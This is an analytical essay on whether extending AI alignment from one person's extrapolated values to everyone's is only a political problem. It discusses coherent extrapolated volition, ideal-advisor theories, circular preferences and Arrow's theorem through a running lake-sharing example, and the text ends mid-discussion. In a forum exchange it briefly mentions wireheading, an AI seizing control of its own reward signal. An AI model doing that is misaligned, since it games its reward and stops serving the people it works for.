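# From One Person's Values to Everyone's: Is the Rest of AI Alignment a Political Problem?

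## The claim, and the terms it rests on

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals or values that people mean it to pursue. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, expressed the worry behind it in 1960, when he wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be quite sure it is the purpose they really want. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) cite that warning and observe that most technical discussion of alignment concerns one person with one AI agent. They call for work on "social value alignment" as well, meaning the alignment of AI systems with a range of voices and perspectives.

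Some people who work on alignment doubt that the social part of the problem needs much research. They think the hard part is getting an AI to work out and serve even one person's considered values. In their view, an AI that can do this for one person can do it for eight billion, and people then only have to agree on whose values it should use. If they are right, alignment researchers can leave that choice to voters and diplomats. If they are wrong, a laboratory could solve the one-person problem, announce that it had solved alignment, and still have no sound way of serving two people who disagree.

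### Extrapolated volition, for one person and for everyone

"Considered values" is vague, and the usual way to make it more precise is extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that has only lemonade. The person fetching it brings lemonade, having pictured what the friend would ask for if they could see inside. This very small extrapolation adds one fact to a model of the friend's mind and acts on the choice it then predicts. An extrapolation can also add arguments. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations in the long run. Self-knowledge can be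 added too. In another Arbital example, a campaigner who wants green shoes outlawed sincerely believes the motive is goodness of heart, but would drop the campaign on seeing a printout of the bitterness actually behind it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). These volitions are what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together", so that the result includes their influence on one another. The AI acts only where their wishes converge and otherwise leaves things open. To use Arbital's example, nearly everyone would presumably want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so it should prevent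 that, but people might never agree on pizza toppings however much they reflected, so it should leave that choice to them. Convergence is not decided by majority vote, since Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one of 60%. He also wants it to take less agreement to block an outcome than to bring one about. He meant CEV as a starting point that could rewrite or replace itself if that turned out to be what humanity wanted.

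So the proposal for everyone has parts that the proposal for one person lacks: growing up together, weighing strong wishes against weak ones, and deciding how much agreement is enough. The dispute is about whether these parts require new discoveries.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the claim runs like this:

1. An AI can faithfully extrapolate the values of any one person and act on them.
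2. The method does not depend on who the person is.
3. Serving many people therefore needs no further technical discovery.
4. So what remains is agreeing whose values to use.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy share a lake. Ana wants to keep it wild, Ben wants to drain it for farmland, and Cy wants to open it to boats. Suppose also that an AI knows their extrapolated values perfectly, and that these are the wishes each would still hold after learning every relevant fact, hearing every argument and examining their own motives closely. The AI can't resolve the conflict by correcting for a mistaken belief, as in the lemonade example, because none of them is mistaken.

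Step 1 is the one-person solution. Nobody has it today, and the rest of the argument rests on it, including on how much the word "faithfully" covers. (An AI that merely follows Ana's instructions in roughly the spirit she intends has not extrapolated anything. Giving Ben and Cy the same kind of AI produces three obedient machines with incompatible orders.)

The conclusion that people are free to choose whose values count depends on step 2. If the method worked on Ana but not on Ben, perhaps because his reflections never settled, then whom an AI could serve would depend on what engineers could build as well as on what people agreed to.

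The argument depends most on step 3. After the first two steps, the AI has a perfect description of what each of the three people wants. It still needs a rule that turns these descriptions into one use of the lake, or a way of dividing things up so that no single decision is necessary. The conclusion that alignment research can stop at one person depends on such a rule already being known, or being so easy to find that nobody would call it a discovery.

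The conclusion that the remaining work belongs to politics depends on step 4, but it does not follow even if everything before it is true. Other people could still have plenty to discover even if engineers do not.

People who say "the rest is politics" can mean at least three things. The boldest is that *only* politics remains. This is also the easiest to refute, because it fails if there is one open question of another kind, such as how to compare Ana's loss with Ben's gain. The second is that *mostly* politics remains. One counterexample doesn't refute this, and testing it means comparing the political part with whatever theory is still missing. The third is that what remains is *small* beside the one-person task, whatever kind of problem it is. Yudkowsky is closest to this third reading, since in 2004 he ranked choosing what an AI should do as easier than keeping it from wiping people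 out.

Someone could accept either reading without the other. They could think the remainder is small but wholly philosophical. Or they could think that only politics remains and that the politics is hopeless, in which case the four steps hold but offer very little comfort.

### Technical, normative and political problems

A technical problem is one that more knowledge of how to build and specify systems would solve. For example, all three neighbours might agree to keep the lake wild, but nobody can define "wild" precisely enough for the AI to act on it. A normative problem is the question of which values or procedure an AI ought to follow, whether or not people agree on it. Examples are whether Ben's wish should count for more because crops feed people, or whether each of the three should have an equal say. A political problem is getting people with different interests and power to accept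 a decision and keep to it, such as getting Ben to leave the pumps switched off if the AI opens the lake to boats.

The normative problem and the political problem can each be solved without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like "whose values?". Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy all come to favor draining the lake and sign an agreement to do it, and the drainage leaves a village downstream without water. They have solved the political problem among themselves, but whether the AI ought to carry out their agreement is still open. Now suppose instead that everybody, including Ben, knows the fair answer is to keep the lake wild, but Ben owns the pumps and intends to use them. In that case they have solved the normative problem and still have nearly all of the political problem left to solve.

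Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, split the alignment problem into a normative part, which concerns what values AI systems should aim for, and a technical part, which concerns how to ensure that the systems act on an intended set of values. In their view, research on the technical part is growing quickly, while the normative part gets relatively little attention. Iason Gabriel had drawn a similar distinction earlier, though he regards the two parts as interrelated.

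Dale and Saad's division of the alignment problem has no political part. The four-step argument has a technical part and a political part, but no normative one. Step 4 treats the question of whose values to use, which Dale and Saad would call normative, as a political question for people to agree on.

Dale and Saad hold that the right target for an AI may change with what the AI can affect. A personal assistant that can significantly affect only its owner can perhaps just follow its owner's preferences. A system able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend on the whims of any one person. Between these are systems that act for a company or a democratic body. For them, the natural suggestion is to aggregate the preferences of certain stakeholders, that is, to turn many people's values into a single ranking or decision. On this view, moving from one person to many changes what the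 AI ought to do, as well as how many minds it has to model.

They add that any target built from human preferences will probably need a procedure to make it precise, since preferences vary from person to person. That procedure might be a referendum or a decision by elected delegates, or it might start from an explicit moral standard, such as allowing only inequalities that benefit the worst off. An AI team that chooses among these makes a normative decision, even if the team doesn't call it one. Deciding whether to count the preferences of sadists is also a normative decision. Dale and Saad mention sadists as a reason to doubt that human preferences are the right target.

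CEV's own defenders address the difficulty early on. In Arbital's discussion, an imagined sceptic raises a familiar objection that people want different things, so whoever picks the way of combining them decides the outcome, and talk of fairness is sophistry. The reply is that some choices are still less selfish than others, and that a designer can ask what the least jerky thing to do would be. That seems a good reply, and it is a moral one, since it appeals to fairness and requires neither engineering nor a signed agreement. Yudkowsky had granted the underlying point in 2004, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that how an AI team grounds its system in humanity makes a difference even if everyone on the team is nice.

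Yudkowsky's theory of ethics offers a way to defend the folding. As Arbital describes the theory, when a person asks what is right, that person's own extrapolated volition fixes the answer. If so, step 1 already includes the normative problem. An AI that has extrapolated Ana knows what Ana, at her wisest, would think fair to Ben and Cy, so no separate question is left for a philosopher. But the AI also knows what Ben and Cy would each think fair, and their answers may differ from Ana's. Arbital concedes that people probably do not all have the same implicit moral questions, so even fully extrapolated people may expect to disagree. If Ana thinks everyone should have an equal say and Ben thinks need should count for more, the AI again has incompatible answers, this time about fairness instead of a lake.

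### The "central dogma"

*All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an exchange about how common the claim is and why people believe it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The exchange began when someone asked why alignment researchers consider human values but not those of animals. One participant answered that most of the difficulty lies in aligning an AI to any values at all, and that one person's values, humanity's, or those of all sentient life would be about equally hard. Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, replied that he had heard this several times and found it implausible because the interests of sentient beings conflict so sharply. He asked where the belief came from.

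Ryan Carey, another participant, agreed that many people in AI safety sincerely hold the belief, but he thought most of them held it because it was an agreed assumption of their community. He divided the reasons for it into intrinsic and instrumental ones. The intrinsic reasons are that many of the basic conceptual problems look the same whichever human the AI serves. Human values are complex in every case. Any AI might wirehead, meaning that it seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was for. It is also hard to say, for any human, how an AI should want its values to change over time. The instrumental reason is that the assumption helps researchers make progress, because those who share it can avoid political topics and fights over whose values to use. Carey compared it to the sequence from DNA to RNA to protein, which molecular biologists build on in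 their work.

He took an illustration from the 2004 paper. In it, Yudkowsky announced that nobody could argue about what CEV would decide on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in such questions, unless they donated to his institute. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, $200 bought a year, and $1,000 bought a free pass until the Singularity. People who wanted to point out a problem or discuss the technical side were exempt. The charge was for speculation, which he thought was enjoyable, useless and distracting.

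Miller took up the biological comparison and called the belief a "central dogma" of AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, thought that unfair. He said people had argued for the belief at length, and that it was a "pretty straightforward inference" for anyone who understood the alignment literature. He pointed to the inner alignment problem, which is that nobody understands how training shapes an AI's goals well enough to predict them. He said developers could not reliably get a powerful AI to do something as simple as maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, let alone pursue a human being's values. Kokotajlo accepted that the belief also helps colleagues stay "focused on the mission", but said this was a reason to promote it, not a reason to think it true.

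A comment thread is not a survey, but people on both sides of this one assumed that the belief is widespread, which fits what Gabriel and Ghazavi noticed about the technical literature. Of the reasons given for it, Carey's intrinsic ones support step 2 well, since problems that look the same for every human suggest a method that works for every human. Kokotajlo's inner alignment point shows that step 1 is very hard. But neither bears much on step 3, because it may well be difficult both to put any goal at all into a powerful AI and to get from one person's values to everyone's.

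Carey sketched a method for step 3, though he said he had no strong view on whether Miller was right. If an AI can align to one human, many copies could align to different, randomly selected humans and simulate a debate among them. The humans would then be asked whether the debate represented them adequately. Carey supposed that this would not be much harder than the one-person case, and as an engineering problem, perhaps it would not be. But somebody has to decide who is eligible for selection, what rules the debate follows, and what happens when Ben reports that it did not represent him, and those are choices about fairness.

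Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave the most direct argument for the step from one person's values to everyone's. He wrote that a single human is already a barely coherent mess of conflicting wants. An AI that truly served one person would have to resolve those conflicts and find outcomes that satisfied every part of that person, so he thought adding more people changes the problem only in degree. He said a weaker one-person solution, an AI that spares its owner's life and follows orders more or less as intended, would not carry over as well. It would yield only an AI that avoids driving humanity extinct and follows the wishes of some subset of people, which he thought a dramatically worse result. His argument therefore depends on how closely a divided group resembles a divided person. When Ana's own wishes conflict, the AI can ask what she would settle on after thinking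 it over, but it can't do the same when her wishes conflict with Ben's, because no single person combines the two of them.

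## What extrapolating one person's values would supply

How much a method for extrapolating Ana's values would help with Ana and Ben together depends on what the method produces. The four-step argument requires only an AI that can faithfully extrapolate one person. Such an AI might work out whether Ana would want Ben to drain the lake, or it might be able to assign a number to every future she might live through. The second kind would be far more useful to somebody trying to serve three neighbours.

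### From a model of the mind to a wish

Yudkowsky introduced volition with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. Yudkowsky's reasons are that Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along and would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Fred would also be happier with B, and would be disappointed on opening A and wish he had taken B.

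For Fred these reasons all support the same box, but in other cases they can conflict. Someone who becomes addicted to heroin might be glad in hindsight that they tried it, though they would have refused if they had understood what it would do to them. An AI would conclude that this person wanted heroin if it went by their hindsight, but not if it went by their informed foresight. An AI therefore needs a more exact definition of "what Fred really wants" before it can compute it.

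Yudkowsky calls the procedure that computes it a dynamic. The input is knowledge about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain or only a rough model of his mind, plus whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond. The output is an estimate of Fred's volition. In 2004 he described everything in between as "something complicated", and he warned that giving a procedure the right name doesn't make it do the right thing. (Somebody could picture Fred replaced with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.)

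A commenter under Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) described the middle of the process more fully. The AI observes a person and builds a model to predict their decisions. If the person mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink the bleach. The AI then separates what the person wants for its own sake from what they believe about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that the person will choose water. To add arguments, the AI runs the model for longer. To add self-knowledge, it gives the model accurate information about itself, and perhaps the option of changing itself.

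Adding self-knowledge is the most contentious of these changes. Suppose Fred decides to murder a man named Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the justification. Fred also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. In the extrapolation, his wish to be rid of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he learns that beings of pure energy don't exist. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modeled Fred is horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

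Almost everybody will be glad of that result, but it took more than extra facts to produce it. The procedure also used Fred's ideals to edit his hatred, though both were part of him. The Arbital article concedes that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. Suppose a zealot's creed tells him to hate his neighbours, but he can't quite bring himself to do it. If the AI strengthens his ideals at the expense of his feelings, he becomes a worse person.

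### Spread, muddle and distance

Even a very good procedure would not give a clear answer to every question, so Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far an AI could rely on an answer. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can know or compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he got one and complain indignantly if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is today. The distance is short for his wish for box B, which he would accept at once. It is medium for his wish to spare Steve, which he would need considerable education and argument to understand. At a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky called the measures ad hoc and expected something more elegant to replace them.

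The same person can have a clear volition on one question and hardly any on another. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and the code he wrote would depend on how those years went. But Fred as he is today already would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

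Yudkowsky's suggestion was that as distance and spread increase, an AI should discount "do this" much faster than it discounts "don't do that". If people's remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, the AI should not fill present-day lives with cheesecake, though it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle get too high, the AI should not guess at all. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way. (Later in the same paper he had second thoughts about building rules like the one for cheesecake into the system from the start, because they might make it too hard to replace with something better.)

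So even a faithful extrapolation of Ana's values might have gaps. It might show that she would oppose poisoning the lake however long she thought about it, but that her opinion of boats depends on which friends she makes next year. An AI that then combines her values with Ben's and Cy's has to decide what to do with a wish that is 70% likely to favor one option, or one that contradicts itself.

### Four possible outputs

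At a minimum, an extrapolation would produce a verdict on one question, such as whether Ana would want Ben to drain the lake. With a verdict from each neighbour, an AI can check whether the neighbours agree, or count votes. It can't look for a compromise, because it doesn't know what else any of them would accept. CEV also requires weighing strong wishes against weak ones, which the AI can't do because a yes or no doesn't show how strong a wish is.

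A full ranking puts all the options in order. Ana would rank a wild lake first, boats second and drainage last, and Ben would rank them in reverse. An AI can see from these rankings that boats are nobody's worst outcome, and it can compare the options in pairs. It can't tell whether Ana thinks boats are nearly as good as a wild lake or nearly as bad as drainage. Arrow's theorem also limits what any rule can do with rankings alone.

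A numerical utility function adds that missing information. Economists usually get the numbers from gambles. Set Ana's best outcome at 1 and her worst at 0. If she is indifferent between boats for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of a wild lake and a 60% chance of drainage, then boats are worth 0.4 to her. Suppose the AI does this for everyone:

| | Wild | Boats | Drained |
|---|---|---|---|
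| Ana | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Cy | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1 |

Boats win, but suppose we multiply all of Ben's numbers by three. He would still make the same choices and accept the same gambles, yet the totals would become 1.3 for a wild lake, 2 for boats and 3 for drainage, and Ben would get his farmland. Even perfect knowledge of each person's choices, taken separately, doesn't determine how large Ben's numbers should be relative to Ana's. That requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment of whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. The AI would also have to construct the numbers because, as Yudkowsky points out, human psychology doesn't use utility functions.

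The richest output is a delegate, a simulated Ana who has learned and reflected and who can argue and negotiate on her behalf. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention a proposal like this from Nick Tarleton, in which the AI extrapolates each person completely and the extrapolated people then negotiate a joint utility function for it to follow. Unlike a table of numbers, delegates might come up with an option nobody had listed, such as keeping boats to the southern half of the lake. They can start negotiating without a common scale, but they need rules of procedure, and what they agree on will depend on what happens if they fail to agree. If Ana's delegate changes her mind during the negotiation, the AI also has to judge whether she has learned something or whether Ben's delegate is just better at arguing.

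The case that the step from one person to many is easy is strongest if the one-person solution produces delegates, because delegates already have much of what that step requires. But a delegate is also the hardest output for the one-person solution to produce, and philosophers have doubted for decades that anyone could even describe a delegate coherently.

### The ideal advisor and its critics

Their doubts concern an older family of theories, which define what is good for a person by what a better-informed version of that person would want. Muehlhauser and Williamson trace the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and find later versions in John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. The simplest version breaks down over trivial cases. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look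 them up. So later versions have the ideal self give advice. What is good for a person is what their ideal self would want their actual self to want. The philosopher Connie Rosati named these ideal-advisor theories. (In earlier work with Louie Helm, Muehlhauser had recommended ideal preference theories as a promising approach to machine ethics.)

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson examine four of his objections and ask whether each is also a problem for extrapolating one person's values. The "too many voices" objection is that people's outlooks change over time, so Ana at 20 and Ana at 60 would have different ideal selves, who may give conflicting advice. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trade-offs.

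Sobel also argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's judgment of another. The best remedy he finds is for the advisor to live every life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and to get all the memories back at the end. But an advisor who suddenly remembers a thousand lives may be unable to say what living any of them was like, and the process might drive her mad. His last objection is that an advisor who has experienced perfection might see the ordinary person as people see a victim of severe brain damage, and advise that this person would be better off dead.

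Muehlhauser and Williamson reply by proposing a parliament, an idea they adapt from Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Ana, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development, and gives some of them seats. These members vote and trade votes with each other. The parliament provides a way to combine the voices, and nobody needs amnesia because no member has to live more than one life. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it doesn't clearly help with the last objection, and that no member can compare her life with all the others. They also admit that if most of Ana's possible lives would drive her insane, picking members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

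Their more general reply is that the two projects have different aims. An ideal-advisor theory is meant to explain what a person's good *is*, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. An AI only needs a way to find out what is good for someone with reasonable accuracy. (The philosopher Dorsey similarly thinks that both critics and defenders in the literature on subjective value have missed that idealization can play very different roles.) This reply works well against the demand for perfect judgment but less well against the conflict among voices. An estimate can be accurate only if there is something to estimate, and if Ana's ideal selves disagree, it isn't obvious what that would be.

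Rosati made two further objections, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review of her article. One is about the ideal advisor's authority. Some people freely point out their friends' faults and feel nothing about the discomfort they cause. To understand that discomfort fully, their ideal advisor would need empathy, and would then presumably advise more tact. Rosati asks why a person without empathy should care what an empathetic advisor wants for them. In her comparison, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

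Beaulieu (1997) answers that people have ideals about what kind of person to be, and that these ideals are as much a part of their motivations as their other desires. Someone who is tactless but would like to be kinder does have a reason to listen. Yudkowsky's formula already provides for such ideals. Neither answer helps with someone who is tactless and happy to be so, and an AI extrapolating everyone's values would encounter many such people.

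Rosati's other objection is that an ideal advisor may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of stubborn obtuseness, the advisor must appreciate both from the inside, and that takes two different kinds of person. An advisor who could do it would be so changeable that she had no character of her own with which to prefer either life. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers how preferences change with the life a person leads, and reaches the compatible conclusion that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it. Their preference between two lives does not determine which is better for them.

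Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. He also suggests a more modest theory, in which the advisor knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing instead of everything there is to know. That seems the best repair available, but it would leave some group members' extrapolated wishes better informed than others'. If Ana can take in more about farming than Ben can about wildlife, someone has to decide whether her wish should count for more.

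### Different routes to a better-informed self

A person's volition can also vary with the order in which the AI adds the knowledge. Suppose one simulated Ana spends ten years reading ecology and then turns to the history of famines, and another reads the same books in the opposite order. The first already loves the lake when she reads about famine, and sees famine as a reason to farm somewhere else. The second already thinks of every valley as land that could feed people when she starts reading ecology. They end up knowing the same facts but may still disagree about the lake, because what each learned first affected how she interpreted the rest.

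Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks what could make any one of these procedures the right one. The question is easy for a robot whose programmers wrote its goal in a particular place in its code, because they can make the robot as clever as they like and then check that the goal hasn't changed. In people, beliefs, habits and wants are mixed together, and idealizing is meant to get a coherent set of values out of the mixture. Nobody has those values beforehand, so nobody can use them to check that the process went well.

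One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or faulty logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would work on her too. She will think it showed her a better way to live if she reads it, and will consider it brainwashing if she doesn't. It's unclear whether the AI should include the novel when it works out what she would want with full information. Another example is a version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he can't explain to the original. He insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being is a wiser version of himself or an alien.

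Carlsmith considers three ways of picking the idealization procedure. The first is to justify it without appeal to the person's own attitudes, and the most promising candidate is full information. The obvious reason to want full information is to avoid mistakes about means, like Fred's mistake about the boxes, but people also expect idealization to settle their inner conflicts. The second is to go by the person's present opinions about how to reflect, though it is hard to see why those opinions should overrule everything else the person cares about. The third is to go by what their idealized self would say about how to reflect, which is circular unless someone has already specified which idealized self to consult. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, and have to create themselves by choosing.

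Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He used the term "spread" for cases such as different routes leading to different Anas, and the AI can measure that spread and leave the question open. He also wanted the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish, so it first checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition. He accepted that this process needs a starting point, and hoped the first version would only need to be good enough to find a better one. Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament can also include Anas who took different routes.

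How good these replies are depends on the question the AI is trying to answer. On whether to turn people into paperclips, nearly every route presumably reaches the same answer, so the choice of route hardly matters. It matters for the lake, because any measure of Ana's spread and the makeup of her parliament both depend on which routes the AI tries and how heavily it weights them. A good-enough first version will correct itself only if different reasonable first versions end up agreeing, and nobody has shown that they do. Unless it does correct itself, whoever builds the one-person solution makes a normative decision about which version of Ana to listen to, before considering Ben or Cy.

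### Conflict inside one person

Robert Miles argued that if Ana contains many possible Anas, an AI that could serve her might already be able to serve a crowd. The strongest evidence for this comes from people with circular preferences. In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these choices, because onions would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple than mushrooms, and mushrooms than onions.

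A quite sensible person can get into this position. Suppose Ana judges pizzas by taste, health and price, and prefers whichever of two toppings does better on at least two of the three:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Onions | Pineapple | Mushrooms |
| Health | Pineapple | Mushrooms | Onions |
| Price | Mushrooms | Onions | Pineapple |

Onions beat pineapple on taste and price, pineapple beats mushrooms on taste and health, and mushrooms beat onions on health and price. Each of her three considerations is consistent, and the circle appears only when she combines them. The arithmetic would be the same if the rows were three people voting by majority.

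Experimenters have observed real people making choices like this. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) concluded from experimental evidence and theoretical arguments that utility theory can't represent people's existing preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. His conclusion covers theories that use only rankings as well as those that use numbers.

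Later work concentrated on preference reversals, in which people choose a safe bet over a risky one and then put a higher price on the risky one. This may show that their preferences are circular, or only that people answer questions about prices differently from questions about choices. It could also come from the way experimenters elicit prices, or from picking one task at random to pay out. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Starmer, Loomes and Sugden, 1991) describes an experiment in which none of these alternatives could produce systematic circles, and it still found them. Researchers still argue over how much of the wider evidence is noise, since people who choose a little differently each time can appear to have circular preferences when they don't. The AI would still need a plan for people whose preferences really are circular.

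The parallel with groups extends beyond the pizza example. In the table of lake values, nothing fixed the scale of Ben's numbers relative to Ana's. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that basically the same problem arises within one life, when an AI has to compare the numbers Ana would assign at 20 with those she would assign at 60. An AI team that had solved this for Ana would have a way to weigh one set of wants against another, and could at least try it on Ana and Ben. But one reader of their post asked why, if people don't accept a parliament of humans as a final solution to comparing different people's well-being, they should accept a parliament of Anas as a solution within Ana. The similarity might mean that both problems are solvable, or that nobody should take the one-person solution for granted.

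Arbital's article lists several ways to help the person with circular tastes. The helper could offer all three pizzas at once and see which one the person takes. Ana could choose among three plans for the lake this way, but three neighbours would first need a rule for choosing together. The helper could measure, from the person's brain chemistry, which pizza they would enjoy most. This method carries over best to the neighbours, provided that intensity in Ana's brain is comparable with intensity in Ben's, and that enjoyment is what matters (Ana might want the lake wild even if she never saw it again). The helper could also let people pick their own toppings and just make sure nothing is poisonous, but the neighbours share a single lake, so they can't each have their own version. Or the helper could work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences go in a circle,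 but doing this for the neighbours would produce three answers, one for each of them.

The article separately advises that if two people want different juice, you should bring a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you should find a kind that one of them likes and the other is lukewarm about, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". Few people would complain about settling juice this way, but flipping a coin is a substantial moral choice when one person wants to drain a lake and another wants to keep it forever, and nothing in either person's volition supports that choice.

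When a result affects only Ana, she can accept it on behalf of everyone it affects, but no one can do this for the neighbours as a group. If she gives up onions for the sake of her health, she bears the loss and gets the benefit, so she can decide that the exchange was worth it. When Ben loses his farmland so that Ana can have her birds, the loss and the benefit go to different people, and no one can make that decision for both of them. An AI could still run its one-person method on all three minds and produce an answer, but Ana's reason for accepting such an answer about herself would not be a reason for Ben to accept it about the lake.

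This difference is easy to overstate. If different reading orders lead to Anas who disagree, there may be no single Ana at the end of the process to approve the result, only today's Ana, who may be badly muddled. People also settle many inner conflicts without approving of anything, as when they are too tired to resist the pizza. And a group can give a kind of approval too, if every member separately accepts a procedure such as the coin. But every member has to agree, and Ben can refuse and go home, while Ana's taste for onions remains part of her.

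### Growing up together

So far Ana has reflected alone, but in CEV she would reflect with other people, because of the clause about having "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky did not want the AI to extrapolate who someone would become if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell, without the social forces that make people nicer. The AI would therefore have to simulate Ana's conversations, friendships and quarrels as well as her private thoughts. Yudkowsky conceded that social interaction in the real world is probably intractable to predict, but he thought one person's volition was at least as hard to predict, and he saw this as another reason to calculate the spread. He also expected that some social influences would not be worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

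Ana's extrapolated wish therefore depends on who is in the simulation with her. She might come to see the lake as sacred if she is among birdwatchers, or to favor draining part of it if she is among farmers who remember a failed harvest. The farmers are changing too, partly because of her, so the AI can't finish extrapolating Ana and then treat the result as fixed when it extrapolates Ben. It has to extrapolate everyone together, as if solving simultaneous equations in which each person's answer depends on everybody else's. Such equations can have more than one solution. The same Ana and Ben might soften each other's views in one solution and harden them in another.

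Tarleton's proposal avoids the circle by extrapolating each person separately and leaving all contact for the negotiation, but this puts each person in something like the padded cell. Ana and Ben would first meet after each had settled on a philosophy, so they would have no chance to change each other's minds while their minds were still open. Extrapolating only one person on everyone's behalf would still require a choice between company and isolation for that person. An AI team that wants Ana to have company has to decide whose company before it extrapolates anybody, so it can't ask the extrapolated Ana.

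## Adding up the values of many people

The third step of the argument is that serving many people needs no further technical discovery. To test this fairly, suppose the earlier steps have gone perfectly, so the AI knows exactly what Ana, Ben and Cy each want, without gaps or contradictions, and lacks only a rule for combining the three. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) similarly assumes that researchers will find a way to learn each person's values accurately. He still calls merging those values the hardest part of aligning an AI with many people, and thinks it is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests. Economists studied how to combine people's values long before anyone thought of giving the task to an AI, and they have proved a good deal about what a rule can and can't do.

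### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

If the AI knows only how each person ranks the options, the obvious rule is to compare the options two at a time by majority vote. This works well with the neighbours' earlier rankings, where boats beat both a wild lake and farmland. But suppose everyone keeps their first choice, while Ben and Cy change their second. Ben now prefers a wild lake to boats because he can't stand motorboats, and Cy would rather look at crops than at a wild lake.

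| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wild | Boats | Farmland |
| Ben | Farmland | Wild | Boats |
| Cy | Boats | Farmland | Wild |

Ana and Ben prefer a wild lake to boats, Ana and Cy prefer boats to farmland, and Ben and Cy prefer farmland to a wild lake. The group's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, as Ana's did with her pizza toppings, although each member's ranking is consistent. If the AI holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the order of the votes determines which option wins. Starting with wild against boats leads to farmland, starting with boats against farmland leads to a wild lake, and starting with farmland against wild leads to boats.

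The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take in everybody's ranking of three or more options and produce one ranking for the group, with no circles in it. He asked for four things:

- The rule gives an answer whatever rankings people happen to have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
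- No single person's preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions. For example, awarding two points for a first place and one for a second avoids circles but breaks the third condition. Suppose Ana and Cy both rank wild first, boats second and farmland last, and Ben ranks boats first, wild second and farmland last. Wild beats boats by 5 points to 4. If Ben then decides that farmland is better than a wild lake, wild drops to 4 points and ties with boats, even though nobody has changed their mind about wild against boats.

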